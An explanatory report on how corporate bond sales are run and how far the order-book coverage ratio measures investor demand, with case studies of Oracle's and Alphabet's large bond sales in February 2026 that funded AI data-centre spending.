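# The Fall in Order-Book Coverage for Big Tech Bond Sales, February to July 2026

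## How is a corporate bond sold, and what does the coverage ratio count?

Investors ordered nearly five dollars of large technology companies' bonds for every dollar sold in February 2026, but less than two by July, according to the asset manager Apollo (2026).

The borrowers were Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The industry calls them hyperscalers, meaning companies that build and run very large data centres. In March, Treasury & Risk put their combined forecasts of capital spending for 2026 at about $650 billion. Amazon alone planned to spend about $200 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment, while Bloomberg's estimates for 21 companies that included Exxon Mobil, Walmart and the largest US-based carmakers totalled $180 billion. The hyperscalers borrowed to help pay for this spending. According to Transport Topics' *Latest Amazon bond demand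 cools after March debt sale* (2026), companies around the world had sold about $335 billion of AI-linked debt in the year to 7 July, more than double the 2025 level.

Much of that debt was in bonds. A company that issues a bond borrows a set sum, pays interest, usually at a fixed rate, and repays the face value (par) on a set date (maturity). The lenders are mostly institutions such as insurers, pension funds and mutual funds. Amazon's bonds are investment grade, which means that rating agencies consider default unlikely and rate the bonds BBB- or higher (Baa3 or higher on Moody's scale). Investment-grade companies borrow often, and the market has a fast routine for selling their bonds.

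### One day, from announcement to trading

A large company can sell bonds in a single day, while a first sale of shares can take weeks or months. *Syndicate Structure, Primary Allocations, and Secondary Market Outcomes in Corporate Bond Offerings* (Bessembinder, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), a study of 5,573 US issues from 2010 to 2018, describes what bankers call a "drive by" deal, in which bonds are priced, allocated and first traded on the same day. This speed is possible because investors already know the borrower from its earlier bonds, and because US rules let a listed company register securities with the regulator in advance and sell them when it likes.

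Before the day of the sale, the company picks a group of banks, called the syndicate, and agrees with them on a fee and rough ranges for the bond's size and price. The banks that run the sale and collect the orders are called bookrunners.

The banks announce the deal in the morning, usually together with the initial price talk, the price at which they suggest the bond might sell. For an investment-grade bond, they state it as a spread, which is the extra yield over a US Treasury bond of similar maturity. Traders measure spreads in basis points, each one hundredth of a percentage point. If the ten-year Treasury yields 4.00% and the banks open at 150 basis points, the new ten-year bond would yield 5.50%. Treasury yields can move during the sale, so de Quinsonas, in *Is Initial Price Talk a genuine price discovery tool?*, advises investors to think in spreads. The spread isolates the extra yield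 the borrower pays because it is a company and not the US government.

In a big sale, the company splits the bonds into tranches, each with its own maturity, interest rate and price talk, because a fund that wants its money back in three years and an insurer with obligations forty years away will not buy the same bond. Amazon offered as many as eight tranches in July, with maturities from three to forty years. Investors place separate orders for each tranche, and the bookrunners record them. The deal's order book is the sum of the orders for all tranches.

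Banks normally open with a higher spread than they expect to end with, because their greatest fear is too few orders to cover the deal. If that happens, according to Euromoney's training guide *Bond Bookbuilding Post-launch*, the borrower may shrink or cancel the deal, or the banks may buy the leftover bonds themselves. A high opening spread attracts early orders, which reassure later investors. How high the banks need to open depends on the market. GlobalCapital's *Heavy primary spread tightening has no place in a bull market* calls opening 40 basis points above the expected result a great tactic when investors are nervous, but a needless one when money is pouring into bond funds.

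Orders arrive over the next few hours, and their total normally reaches its highest point, called the peak book, at this opening spread. When there are several times as many orders as bonds, the banks announce a lower spread and see which investors keep their orders. *Raising Bond Capital in Segmented Markets* (Siani, 2022) describes four rounds of this in a day, each with a new spread and a new count of orders. In July the banks cut the spread on Amazon's forty-year tranche from about 1.45 percentage points over Treasuries to about 1.25.

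Each time the banks cut the spread, some investors trim or withdraw their orders. A fund that found the bond attractive at 145 basis points may have better uses for its money at 125. Unless investors cut or cancel their orders at any spread or deal size they will not accept, the banks cannot tell where real demand stops. *Pre-sounding, bookbuilding and allocations* (2018), a guide to European practice from the International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade body, treats these changes as essential. The final book consists of the orders that remain once the banks have set the last spread.

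*Demand Elasticity in the Primary Market for Corporate Bonds* (Hotchkiss, Wang and Zhao, 2026) has the best figures on how far a US order book usually shrinks. It covers the peak and final order books for 2,955 investment-grade dollar bonds issued between October 2019 and December 2023. On average, the banks opened with a spread of 159 basis points and cut it to 134. The average peak book was $3.4 billion, or 4.4 times the bonds on sale, and the average final book was $2.8 billion. The typical bond lost 18.6% of its orders between the two. Dividing each bond's loss of orders by its cut in spread gives an average loss of a little under 0.8% of the book per basis point.

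A large loss of orders need not be alarming. GlobalCapital's *Don’t fear attrition, watch the spread* points out that if half the investors dropped out after a deep cut in the spread, the borrower may have had plenty of demand and bargained hard. The opening spread may also just have been far too generous.

Late in the day, the company and its banks set the final size and spread. If there are plenty of orders, the company may sell more than it first planned, which bankers call upsizing. It may sell less or accept a higher interest rate if there are too few. Every investor in a tranche pays the same price.

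That price normally gives investors a slightly higher spread than the company's older bonds offer, because they could buy those from one another in the secondary market instead. The new-issue concession is the spread on the new bond minus the spread on the same borrower's comparable existing bonds. To use invented numbers, if Amazon's older ten-year bonds trade at 70 basis points over Treasuries and it sells a new one at 75, the concession is 5 basis points. Siani measured something close to this, the gap between a bond's spread at issue and the average spread at which investors traded the same bond by the end of the next day. That gap averaged 8 basis points in US data that run mostly from 2010 to 2020, rose to 30 in the Covid-19 crisis, and had reached 55 in the financial crisis of 2008–2009.

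The next step is allocation, which means deciding how many bonds each investor gets. In Euromoney's example, a company wants €500 million and holds orders for €2 billion, so the banks must propose which investors to scale back and by how much. ICMA's guide allows some preference for long-term holders over investors with a history of "flipping", which means selling a new bond at once for a quick profit. The company also has a say, and a few frequent borrowers allocate the bonds themselves. In the US, one bookrunner makes the allocation for the whole syndicate. Bessembinder and colleagues found that the median bond went to only 91 investors and that the median allotment for investment-grade bonds was $6.7 million.

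Trading in the secondary market starts almost immediately. The banks want the bond to open slightly above par, so that the first buyers have a small gain and the company gives up little by underpricing. If the order book was weaker than they had hoped, the banks can allocate slightly more bonds than the company is issuing. This leaves them short, so they have to buy some bonds back in the market, which supports the price. For investment-grade issues the excess is small, averaging about 1.4% of the deal in Bessembinder and colleagues' sample.

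### Orders divided by bonds

The coverage ratio takes two numbers from that day:

**Coverage ratio = investor orders ÷ amount sold**

Bankers and reporters also call the coverage ratio the cover ratio or the bid-to-cover. A ratio of 1.0x means investors have ordered exactly the amount of bonds for sale. Anything lower means they have ordered less than that amount.

In a hypothetical $10 billion bond sale, orders reach $45 billion in the late morning. The banks then cut the spread, investors withdraw $15 billion of orders, and the final book is $30 billion. The coverage ratio is 4.5x on the peak book and 3.0x on the final book. News stories published during a sale can only report the orders so far, and later stories may still quote the peak. For example, the $62 billion that Transport Topics reported for Amazon's July sale was "peak demand". Siani's data, by contrast, count orders at the final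 spread. Comparing the peak ratio of one deal with the final ratio of another can therefore show a fall or a rise even when investor demand was the same.

The coverage ratio depends on the amount sold as well as the orders. If the company in the example sees strong orders and raises the deal from $10 billion to $15 billion, the ratio falls by a third even though no investor has changed an order.

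| | $10 billion sold | $15 billion sold |
|---|---|---|
| Peak book of $45 billion | 4.5x | 3.0x |
| Final book of $30 billion | 3.0x | 2.0x |

Coverage falls by a third even though investors want as many bonds as before. The company has borrowed $5 billion more at the same spread, which most finance directors would consider a good result.

An increase of that size is realistic. Amazon went to the US market in March with guidance of $25 billion to $30 billion and sold $37 billion. Treasury & Risk reported orders of about $126 billion, or 3.4x the amount sold. The same orders would have given 4.2x if Amazon had stopped at $30 billion, and 5.0x at $25 billion. This comparison assumes that nobody withdrew because the deal had grown, which may not be quite right, since ICMA's guide mentions deal size as one of the limits that investors set. Even so, it is fairly clear that enlarging the deal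 lowered the ratio. Because companies enlarge deals when orders are strong, strong demand itself tends to lower the ratio. AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026) reports that early orders of about US$5 billion gave Alphabet room to enlarge its financing when it first sold bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars, in November 2026. Those orders included some from the banks arranging the sales, so the "investor" orders in the formula may not all come from outside investors.

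Apollo defines its cover ratio for a single tranche, whereas press reports of a big sale usually give one total for the whole deal. Suppose the $10 billion sale consisted of an $8 billion five-year tranche with $20 billion of final orders and a $2 billion forty-year tranche with $10 billion. The tranche ratios would be 2.5x and 5.0x, and their simple average would be 3.75x. The deal as a whole would be 3.0x covered, because the simple average gives the small tranche the same weight as the large one.

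For the peak book, the 4.4x figure from Hotchkiss and colleagues is a fair guide to ordinary coverage in the years before the AI borrowing boom. For the final book, Siani reports that orders regularly exceeded two or three times the bonds on sale between 2010 and 2020. Bloomberg's average for US investment-grade deals in 2026 was about 4.1x in March and about 4x in July, though Bloomberg did not specify whether it counts peak or final orders. A ratio under two is low by any of these standards, though any ratio above one still means there are enough orders to sell every bond.

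In bond-market reporting, "5x oversubscribed", "5x covered" and "a cover ratio of 5x" normally all mean that orders were five times the size of the deal. Read literally, "five times oversubscribed" could mean that the excess alone was five times the deal, which would make total orders six times, but almost nobody uses it that way. Apollo, for example, defines a deal with orders of three times the amount sold as "3x oversubscribed", although the surplus is only twice the amount sold.

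### Two ratios with similar names

The coverage ratio of a bond sale is different from the interest coverage ratio in company accounts, which divides a company's earnings over a period, usually before interest and tax, by the interest it owes for that period. A company that earns $50 billion and owes $5 billion of interest has interest coverage of 10x. Interest coverage helps show whether a company can pay its lenders, while the coverage ratio of a bond sale compares investors' orders with the amount on sale. A very safe company can have low order-book coverage when it borrows a great deal at once. Coverage can also be high for a risky company if it pays enough interest. Siani gives the example of the retailer Nordstrom, which sought $600 million in April 2020, when the pandemic had closed all its shops. It offered 8.75%, its highest bond yield since before the 2008 crisis, and received $6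 billion of orders.

The bid-to-cover ratio of a US government bond auction is a closer comparison. The US Treasury's *Sale and Issue of Marketable Book-Entry Treasury Bills, Notes, and Bonds*, the legal rulebook for these auctions, defines it as the face value of all bids divided by the face value of the securities awarded, excluding the Federal Reserve's bids and awards for its own account. The coverage ratio for a company's bond is calculated the same way but from different inputs.

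The Treasury announces beforehand how much it will sell. Large bidders name the yield they want, and smaller ones can ask for up to $10 million at whatever yield the auction produces. Bids at the lowest yields are filled first, and all winners pay one price, set by the highest yield accepted, according to US Treasury's *FAQs about Auctions*. No bank allocates the bonds, so none can favour a long-term investor such as an insurer over a hedge fund. A bidder who asked for too high a yield gets nothing, but that bid still counts in the coverage ratio. In this one respect, the Treasury's figure resembles a company's peak book more than its final book, since both include demand that disappears at the final price.

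The US Treasury also holds bidders in its auction to their bids once the closing time has passed, so a fund that bids for $1 billion of notes must be ready to pay for all of them. In a company's bond sale, an investor can cut or withdraw an order while the banks are still adjusting the spread and, according to Euromoney's guide, even after the book has closed to new orders. Reputation is the main restraint on investors. Siani argues that they have reason to state their true demand because they will deal with the same banks at the next sale, but an investor who expects to receive only part of an order may still inflate it.

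The public also learns the two figures in different ways. The US Treasury began printing the bid-to-cover ratio in every announcement of auction results in June 1998. For corporate sales, Siani relied on two data firms that survey the banks each day, and newspapers rely largely on unnamed people close to the deal. British investors have pressed for more regular disclosure. In its *Guidelines for New Issue Transactions in Fixed Income* (2015), the Investment Association asks banks to give investors the coverage of the order book and a breakdown of who received the bonds within 48 hours of pricing. It also asks them not to disclose the size of the book until it closes.

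## How well does an order book measure demand?

Even if banks published every order, the total would not equal the amount of bonds investors want to own. Banks cannot fill every order in a popular sale, so regular buyers ask for more than they want. A fund that wants $100 million of a bond will ask for $400 million if it expects to receive a quarter of its order, or $200 million if it expects half. The industry calls this padding, or order inflation.

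### How padding changes the ratio

A fund that pads works backwards from the bonds it wants:

**Order = amount wanted ÷ share of the order the fund expects to receive**

Suppose 125 funds each want $100 million of a $10 billion bond, so real demand is $12.5 billion. If the banks fill the same share of every order, the size of the book depends on what the funds expect.

| Share each fund expects | Order per fund | Order book | Coverage ratio | Share each fund gets | Bonds each fund gets |
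|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $400 million | $50 billion | 5.0x | 20% | $80 million |
| Half | $200 million | $25 billion | 2.5x | 40% | $80 million |
| All of it | $100 million | $12.5 billion | 1.25x | 80% | $80 million |

The funds want and receive the same bonds in every row, yet coverage is four times as high in the top row as in the bottom one.

Padding can also lead to more padding. The funds that ordered $400 million each received only 20% of it, so next time they may order $500 million each. The book would then reach $62.5 billion, the banks would fill 16% of every order, and each fund would get $80 million again. *Investor demand in syndicated bond issuances* (Hillebrand, Mravlak and Schwendner, 2022) describes how this could happen within a single sale, when investors see the banks cut the spread quickly, conclude that the book is large, and raise their orders a second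 time.

The process can run in reverse, because padding is risky when orders are scarce. If a fund wants $100 million of bonds but orders $400 million, and the banks fill 60% of the order, it gets $240 million and has to sell the extra $140 million, perhaps at a loss. Funds that fear this will order less even if they want as many bonds as before. A modest fall in real demand can therefore cause a much larger fall in coverage. If real demand in the example drops by a fifth, to $10 billion, and the funds expect to receive half of what they order instead of a quarter, the book shrinks from $50 billion to $20 billion and coverage falls by 60%, from 5x to 2x.

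A huge order book can be a poor measure of demand, as the 2019 bond sale by Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, showed. Orders for the $12 billion bond at one point reached $100 billion, or 8.3 times the amount sold, and the company paid a lower yield than the Saudi government did on comparable debt. Demand disappeared after pricing, and the bonds fell below their issue price. GlobalCapital's *Order inflation takes blame for Aramco bond slide* treats this as proof that investors were still padding their orders.

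### How common is padding?

It is hard to tell how well an order book measures demand, because outsiders can at best see investors' orders, not how many bonds they actually wanted. Investors' complaints are easy to find but are weak evidence, because those complaining would gain from a bigger share of the bonds. In Euromoney's *The big bond squeeze*, for example, large investors complain that all other buyers inflate their orders, while small ones say they are unfairly squeezed out.

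Hillebrand and his colleagues had better data, covering 11,935 individual orders from 97 bond sales between January 2014 and September 2020. The borrowers were the EFSF and the ESM, the two funds that the euro area set up to lend to governments in trouble. The researchers reasoned that if padding made books large, the orders in them would be unusually large, whereas broad interest would bring in more orders. The number of orders had a correlation of 87% with the size of the book, against 61% for the average order size. They conclude that there was no sign that orders were significantly inflated and that orders are a good measure of demand.

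That is the best direct evidence against the padding story, but it may not carry over to the hyperscalers. Orders in the sample came to €545 billion for €259 billion of bonds, or about 2.1x, so investors could expect to receive nearly half of what they asked for and had limited reason to pad. A correlation of 61% also leaves room for some of it. And if every investor always doubled its order, the test would find nothing, because the number of orders would still explain most of the differences between books. (One of the authors worked at the ESM, which has an interest in its order books being genuine.)

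Regulators and trade bodies have treated inflated orders as a real problem. Such orders have been illegal under the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation since July 2016, according to GlobalCapital's *Tackling inflated orders is everyone's duty*, which suggests that banks publish statistics before allocation to expose the worst offenders. GlobalCapital's *MAR rules fail to curb order inflation* reports that soon after the rules took effect, three years before the Aramco sale, several bankers who run bond sales said the practice was far from dying out.

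Under ICMA's *Primary Market Handbook* (2020), the updates banks give investors during a sale should leave out orders that the banks know, or reasonably suspect, to be inflated. The 2023 edition adds a general note that banks question suspicious orders and exclude those they know to be inflated. But inflated orders are hard to identify, because a $400 million order from a large insurer looks the same whether the insurer wants $400 million of bonds or $100 million.

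### Buyers who plan to sell

Some investors want the bonds they order, but only to sell them at a small profit within a day or two. *Institutional Allocations in the Primary Market for Corporate Bonds* (Nikolova, Wang and Wu, 2018) uses trades by US insurers from 2002 to 2014 to estimate that investors earned $41 billion in first-day profits on their allocations of new bonds. Investors who had traded more with the bank running the sale tended to earn more. A fund without such a relationship has a stronger reason to pad its order, since it can expect a smaller share.

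Nikolova and Wang (2022), in *Corporate Bond Flipping*, followed 998 insurance groups through 8,004 investment-grade bonds issued from 2002 to 2018. The insurers sold 6% of their allotments within two days. Nikolova and Wang put the upper limit for all investors at 9% of the bonds issued. Siani counts every sale in the first week and gets a higher figure, about 20%. The share of a typical order book that belongs to these "flippers" could be larger than either figure, because a flipper may pad its order heavily and the banks may give it very little.

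Banks try to keep flippers out. Nikolova and Wang found that insurers who sold their allotments back to the banks that had run the sale received less profitable allotments from those banks later. Insurers seem to know this, because they sold only 35% of their flipped bonds to those banks, even though the banks paid better prices than other dealers.

Flippers matter for the ratio because they respond more strongly than long-term investors to a low price. Siani estimates that one extra basis point of issuance premium, the gap between a bond's spread at issue and its spread in early trading, raises demand from short-term investors by 7% and from long-term investors by only 3%. A company that offers a generous spread will attract a bigger book with a larger share of flippers. Nordstrom's heavily oversubscribed bond in April 2020 is an extreme case. Short-term investors bought 40% of it, about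 double the usual share, and the spread fell by more than 100 basis points within the first day, so the retailer could probably have borrowed for less.

Flippers are still real demand, because they pay for the bonds and hold them until a slower buyer arrives. In Siani's model, they raise the average issuance premium by 4 basis points but also help the market absorb large amounts of new debt when other investors hold back.

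### The opening spread and the orders that leave

The banks' choice of opening spread also affects the peak book. *Lifting the veil* (Wang, 2021), the first study of how US corporate bond prices move during a sale, found that banks open at a higher spread when they are less certain of demand. A high opening spread can therefore produce a large early book when investors are nervous.

At the withdrawal rate Hotchkiss and colleagues measured, opening 10 basis points higher might add about 8% to the peak order book, or roughly $3 billion on a $40 billion book. That could make a decent sale look slightly better, but it could not raise coverage from 2x to 5x. Confusing peak and final books makes a bigger difference, because average final coverage in their sample was 3.5x, about 0.9x below the peak.

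A quarter of the bonds lost less than 10% of their orders to withdrawals, and another quarter lost more than 25%. Padding inflates these losses. When a fund that wanted $100 million cancels a $400 million order, the book shrinks by four times the demand lost. Amazon's book also shrank during its July sale, but we can't tell from the size of the drop alone how many real buyers left.

Banks may also have their own reasons to prefer a large book. Siani found that banks get smaller books when they sell their own bonds than when they sell comparable bonds for other companies. Siani infers that banks give investors a slightly generous spread when someone else is paying for it. If so, part of the usual 3x or 4x coverage comes from the banks' pricing.

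The size of the deal has a larger effect than any of this. Hotchkiss and colleagues' regressions imply that when the same company sells a bond twice as large, peak coverage is lower by about 1.9 and final coverage by about 1.5, other things equal. If the larger bond attracted no extra orders, peak coverage would halve from the average of 4.4x, a fall of 2.2, so orders seem to grow very little with the size of the bond. However, their average bond was only $859 million. A $25 billion deal in eight tranches averages more than $3 billion per tranche, about the size of the largest 1% of bonds in Siani's data, so the estimate can't be expected to hold precisely at that scale.

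### Who reports the numbers?

Order-book figures all come from the banks, directly or indirectly. The data firms Siani used had order books for 93% of investment-grade bonds, but only 19% of riskier, high-yield bonds. Broad coverage doesn't ensure that the figures are accurate. A banker has a reason to give a reporter a large early total, because it may attract more orders, but less reason to tell the reporter when the book shrinks.

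Bankers take care over what investors hear about the biggest deals. Mariya Entina, a portfolio manager at DoubleLine, said in August 2026 that a bank preparing a $20 billion sale would never publish an above-average forecast of that week's bond sales, because it would expose the deal and scare off buyers. Her remark appears in 凤凰网's *发债2000亿一卖就崩，华尔街被迫拉黑快钱炒家* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg. A single order-book total without a time of day or a named source therefore deserves some caution, though this doesn't mean that the published totals are false.

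### Telling a loss of demand from a change in orders

The coverage ratio carries some information about demand. In Hotchkiss and colleagues' sample, each additional 1x of peak coverage went with an extra fall of about half a basis point in the bond's yield when trading began. On that estimate, the yield on a bond with 5x peak coverage would fall about 1.5 basis points more than the yield on one with 2x. That difference matters to a trader, but it is small given how far apart the two ratios are.

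A high coverage ratio can also accompany expensive borrowing. During the Covid-19 crisis, coverage was exceptionally high even though companies were selling their bonds well below what the market would pay. Hotchkiss and colleagues think the banks wanted many more orders than they had bonds to sell because investors had become less responsive to price, so a few dropped orders or quick sales could have pushed the bonds below their issue price. In calmer conditions, a small rise in spread brings in many buyers, so banks can manage with a smaller book and the company pays less to borrow.

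A fall in the ratio therefore shows that investors ordered fewer dollars of bonds for each dollar sold. To find out why, one needs the dollar totals at the peak and the end, the opening and final spreads, the new-issue concession, and the bond's spread over its first few days of trading. The main explanations should leave different traces:

| Why the ratio fell | New-issue concession | First days of trading |
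|---|---|---|
| Investors want fewer bonds at the old spread | Higher | Weak, unless the concession rose enough |
| Investors pad less | Little changed | Little changed |
| Flippers stay away | Little changed, or higher if they are hard to replace | Stronger |
| Banks open at a lower spread | Little changed | Little changed |
| The company sells more bonds | Higher if buyers are near their limits | Weak if the concession is too small |

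The concession is probably the most useful of these measures, because it shows what the company had to pay to sell the bonds. Hillebrand and colleagues found that it was usually lower when the book was large, with a correlation of −0.37. Orders from pension funds and insurers, however, rose with the concession, as one would expect of buyers who want the bonds for their yield.

First-day trading helps show whether the buyers in a small order book were committed or reluctant. BlackRock's $12.5 billion bond for a Meta data centre, sold in 2026, had below-average coverage, but the banks steered it towards pension funds and insurers, and its spread narrowed as soon as trading began. According to 凤凰网, spreads on about two-thirds of investment-grade bonds normally narrow within a few days. BlackRock paid a yield of 7.5% to achieve this, so the bond's early trading does not show that demand would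 have been strong at a low yield.

Both measures can mislead. Investors who expect a large sale may sell the company's older bonds beforehand, which raises the spread on those bonds and makes the concession on the new one look small. The banks can support early trading by buying back bonds they overallocated. *Overallocation and Secondary Market Outcomes in Corporate Bond Offerings* (2022), a later version of the study by Bessembinder and colleagues, found that bonds that received this support still gained less than others, and that institutions tended to sell them. If a company's ratio falls while its concession rises and its new bonds weaken despite the banks' support, less padding no longer explains the fall well, and investors probably wanted fewer bonds at the price on offer.

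## How strong was demand in February 2026?

Oracle and Alphabet sold $45 billion of dollar bonds a week apart in February 2026, and investors placed more than $229 billion of orders for them.

### Oracle's record order book

Oracle, a business-software company that now also builds data centres for AI firms, was the first to sell, issuing $25 billion of bonds in eight tranches on Monday 2 February. Orders peaked at $129.45 billion, according to Informa Connect's *Big Volume From a Thin Calendar*, more than any investment-grade company had drawn before. The Star's *Oracle US$25bil bond frenzy helps ease fears*, which carries Bloomberg's story, gives a figure of $126 billion. The higher figure is probably more accurate, because Informa Connect also lists peak orders for each tranche, and these add up to $129.45 billion.

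| Maturity | Amount sold | Peak orders | Opening spread | Final spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $3.0 billion | $12.2 billion | 125 bp | 95 bp |
| 5 years | $3.5 billion | $15.8 billion | 145 bp | 115 bp |
| 7 years | $3.0 billion | $16.6 billion | 160 bp | 130 bp |
| 10 years | $5.0 billion | $25.4 billion | 175 bp | 145 bp |
| 20 years | $2.25 billion | $15.1 billion | 200 bp | 170 bp |
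| 30 years | $5.0 billion | $24.2 billion | 210 bp | 180 bp |
| 40 years | $2.75 billion | $17.4 billion | 225 bp | 195 bp |

The eighth tranche, $500 million of three-year notes with a floating interest rate, drew another $2.8 billion.

The banks cut the spread by 30 basis points on all seven fixed-rate tranches. At the withdrawal rate Hotchkiss and colleagues measured, a cut that size would normally cause investors to withdraw more than a fifth of their orders. Oracle lost about 16% of its orders, which left a final book of about $109 billion.

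Oracle's orders set a record in dollar terms partly because the sale was so large, at $25 billion. Orders peaked at 5.2 times the amount sold. GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, sold $2.6 billion of bonds on the same day and ended with orders for 8.2 times that amount. But coverage normally falls as deals get bigger, so 5.2 times indicates stronger demand on a $25 billion sale than it would on a smaller one.

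### Why a weaker borrower drew so many orders

Bond investors had worried more about Oracle than about any other hyperscaler. Its BBB rating is two steps above junk (below investment grade), while Alphabet has AA+ and Meta AA-. Many of its new data centres were for OpenAI, which had over $1 trillion of obligations and only about $20 billion of revenue (Lichtenberg and Roytburg, 2026, *Oracle defused ‘the key risk going into 2026,’ BofA argues*). Oracle's bonds had traded like junk for weeks. IFR's *US$50bn funding blitz shows Oracle’s market access* (2026) puts Oracle's debt after the sale at almost $133 billion and reports that analysts expected it to approach $300 billion by the end of the decade. A group of investors was suing Oracle, alleging that it had misled them in an earlier bond sale about how much it would need to borrow.

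Much of the worry was about future bond sales. If investors expect a company to keep selling large amounts of bonds, they want a higher spread today, because each sale may push down the price of the bonds they already hold.

Oracle (2026) addressed this the day before the sale by announcing that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during 2026, about half of it in equity. The equity would consist of preferred securities that pay a dividend and later convert into shares, plus up to $20 billion of ordinary shares that Oracle could sell gradually on the stock market. The other half would come from a single bond sale, and Oracle did not expect to issue any more bonds that year. Some bond investors had expected $40 billion to $60 billion of new debt.

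Shareholders would put up half the money, so bondholders faced less new debt than many had feared. Oracle's promise to hold only one bond sale in 2026 probably also concentrated demand, since a fund that wanted new bonds had one day to order them.

Spreads on Oracle's existing bonds narrowed by about 30 basis points after the announcement. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Oracle clears the supply cloud with record demand* takes this as evidence that the earlier weakness had more to do with uncertain supply than with Oracle's finances. That may be right, but we can't separate the two effects, because Oracle promised fewer bonds and more equity together, and the equity also improved its finances.

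The bonds also paid well. Oracle's ten-year bond yielded 5.73%, a spread of 145 basis points, when the average BBB-rated US company paid a spread of about 95. Robert Schiffman and Alex Reid of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the forty-year spread might eventually narrow by 50 basis points from the opening 225. Investors who agreed had a good reason to order early, but by the end of the day the banks had cut the spread by 30 basis points, which saved Oracle interest and left investors only 20 basis points of the expected narrowing.

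Sources differ on whether Oracle paid a new-issue concession. Informa Connect compared the new bonds' final spreads with those of Oracle's existing bonds on the day of the sale. It found concessions ranging from zero to −3 basis points and averaging −0.86, so the new bonds paid slightly less than the old ones on average. IFR reports that the bonds came with concessions to entice investors, which fits the opening spreads better than the final ones. Oracle's existing ten-year bonds had traded at a spread of about 175 basis points before the company announced its financing plan, so the plan seems to have saved Oracle far more than any bargaining over the last few basis points.

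### What happened to Oracle's shares and bonds

Oracle's shares rose by about 2% on Monday morning but closed almost 3% down. Lichtenberg and Roytburg trace the reversal to a post on X in which the company said a deal between OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had "zero impact" on its own dealings with OpenAI. Investors had been reading reports that Nvidia might put less money into OpenAI than planned, and the post seems to have reminded them how much Oracle depended on one customer. By Friday the shares were at $136.48, another 14.7% below Monday's close, according to IFR's *Oracle takes bottom-up approach to funding 2026 capex* (2026).

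Oracle's shares could fall even while investors wanted its bonds. Selling new shares gives bondholders more protection against losses but leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company, and the lower the price, the more shares Oracle has to sell. Oracle had not begun its $20 billion share programme as of 10 March (Oracle, 2026). Shareholders also bear most of the loss if AI data centres earn less than Oracle hopes, while bondholders only need Oracle to stay solvent.

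The new bonds also did poorly, however. By the end of the week, spreads on the longest ones had widened by 15 to 20 basis points, undoing at least half of the cut the banks had made on Monday. Informa Connect's *Brain and Brawn* attributes this to nervousness in the wider market during a rough week for software companies. But investors had ordered $17.4 billion of the forty-year bond and received $2.75 billion. Those who still wanted more could now buy it for less, and too few did to hold the price. Some of the unfilled orders were probably inflated or came from investors hoping for a quick gain.

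### Alphabet's three currencies and its 100-year bond

Alphabet sold $20 billion of dollar bonds in seven tranches on 9 February, after first expecting to sell $15 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Embarks on Global Bond Spree to Fund Record Spending* (2026). Reuters' *Alphabet bonds' lack of guardrails highlights investor confidence* (2026) puts the orders at over $100 billion. Reuters gives only this total and does not say when it was measured, so it is probably the peak. Orders were just over 5 times the amount sold, and would have been 6.7 times if Alphabet had sold only $15 billion.

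Alphabet got these orders at much lower spreads than Oracle. MNI's *PIPELINE* (2026) lists 27 basis points on the three-year bond, 63 on the ten-year and 95 on the forty-year. The ten-year and forty-year spreads were less than half of what Oracle had paid a week earlier. Generous yields and relief about supply could partly explain Oracle's orders, but they explain little of Alphabet's, so Alphabet's orders are better evidence that investors wanted hyperscaler debt in February.

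Investors also accepted few protections. Most investment-grade bonds carry a change-in-control covenant, a clause that protects bondholders if the company gets a new owner. Alphabet's bonds did not have one. Oracle's also lacked one, according to Anthony Canales of the research firm Covenant Review, who told Reuters that investors saw little risk of needing such clauses at companies this large.

On 10 February Alphabet also sold its first sterling and Swiss franc bonds, worth £5.5 billion and CHF 3.055 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026). Each was the largest corporate bond sale ever in its market, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026). Reuters puts the two-day total at $31.51 billion. A source cited in 9fin's *Alphabet century sterling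 steals spotlight in triple currency spree* said Alphabet probably wanted a wider range of investors and less exposure to exchange rates. Interest rates on the franc bonds were also very low, from 0.43% on the three-year bond to 1.87% on the one due in 2051.

The sterling bonds drew £30 billion of orders, about 5.5 times the amount sold. According to Nick Hayes of AXA IM, that was more than companies' total sales of senior sterling bonds in 2025. The most heavily covered tranche was a £1 billion bond that pays 6.125% a year until 2126. No technology company had sold a 100-year bond since Motorola and IBM in the 1990s. City AM's *Google’s 100-year bond ‘plays into’ AI bubble fears* reports £9.5 billion of orders for it, or 9.5 times the amount sold. TechRepublic's *Alphabet Launches Rare 100-Year Bond to Fund Massive AI Push* reports £5.75 billion of orders for an expected £750 million, which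 looks like a count from earlier in the sale.

Pension funds and life insurers are the natural buyers of a 100-year bond because they owe payments many decades from now and want income that lasts as long. City AM describes strong demand from both groups, though neither Alphabet nor its banks published a list of buyers. These investors had few alternatives, since only Oxford University, the Wellcome Trust (a medical charity) and the French energy company EDF had sold 100-year bonds in sterling before.

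City AM reports a yield of roughly 6%, or 70 basis points above the 30-year gilt (a UK government bond), while Semafor's *Google goes long with 100-year bond* (2026) reports 120 basis points above gilts. They probably used different gilts for comparison. Greg Venizelos, a strategist at the wealth manager St James's Place, called demand "solid rather than exceptional" because the bond was not trading at a notable premium after the sale. His is a better test of demand than the 9.5x coverage. If investors had truly wanted the £8.5 billion of bonds they didn't get, some of them should have bid up the price.

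### Was February unusual?

The hyperscalers had drawn similar order books the previous autumn.

| Dollar bond sale | Amount sold | Peak or early orders | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, 24 September 2025 | $18 billion | $88 billion | 4.9x |
| Meta, 30 October 2025 | $30 billion | $125 billion | 4.2x |
| Amazon, 17 November 2025 | $15 billion | $80 billion | 5.3x |
| Oracle, 2 February 2026 | $25 billion | $129 billion | 5.2x |
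| Alphabet, 9 February 2026 | $20 billion | over $100 billion | over 5.0x |

Demand was a little stronger in February than in the autumn. The two February sales together were about 5.1x covered, compared with about 4.7x for the three autumn sales. Most of that gap comes from Meta's sale, which was also the largest.

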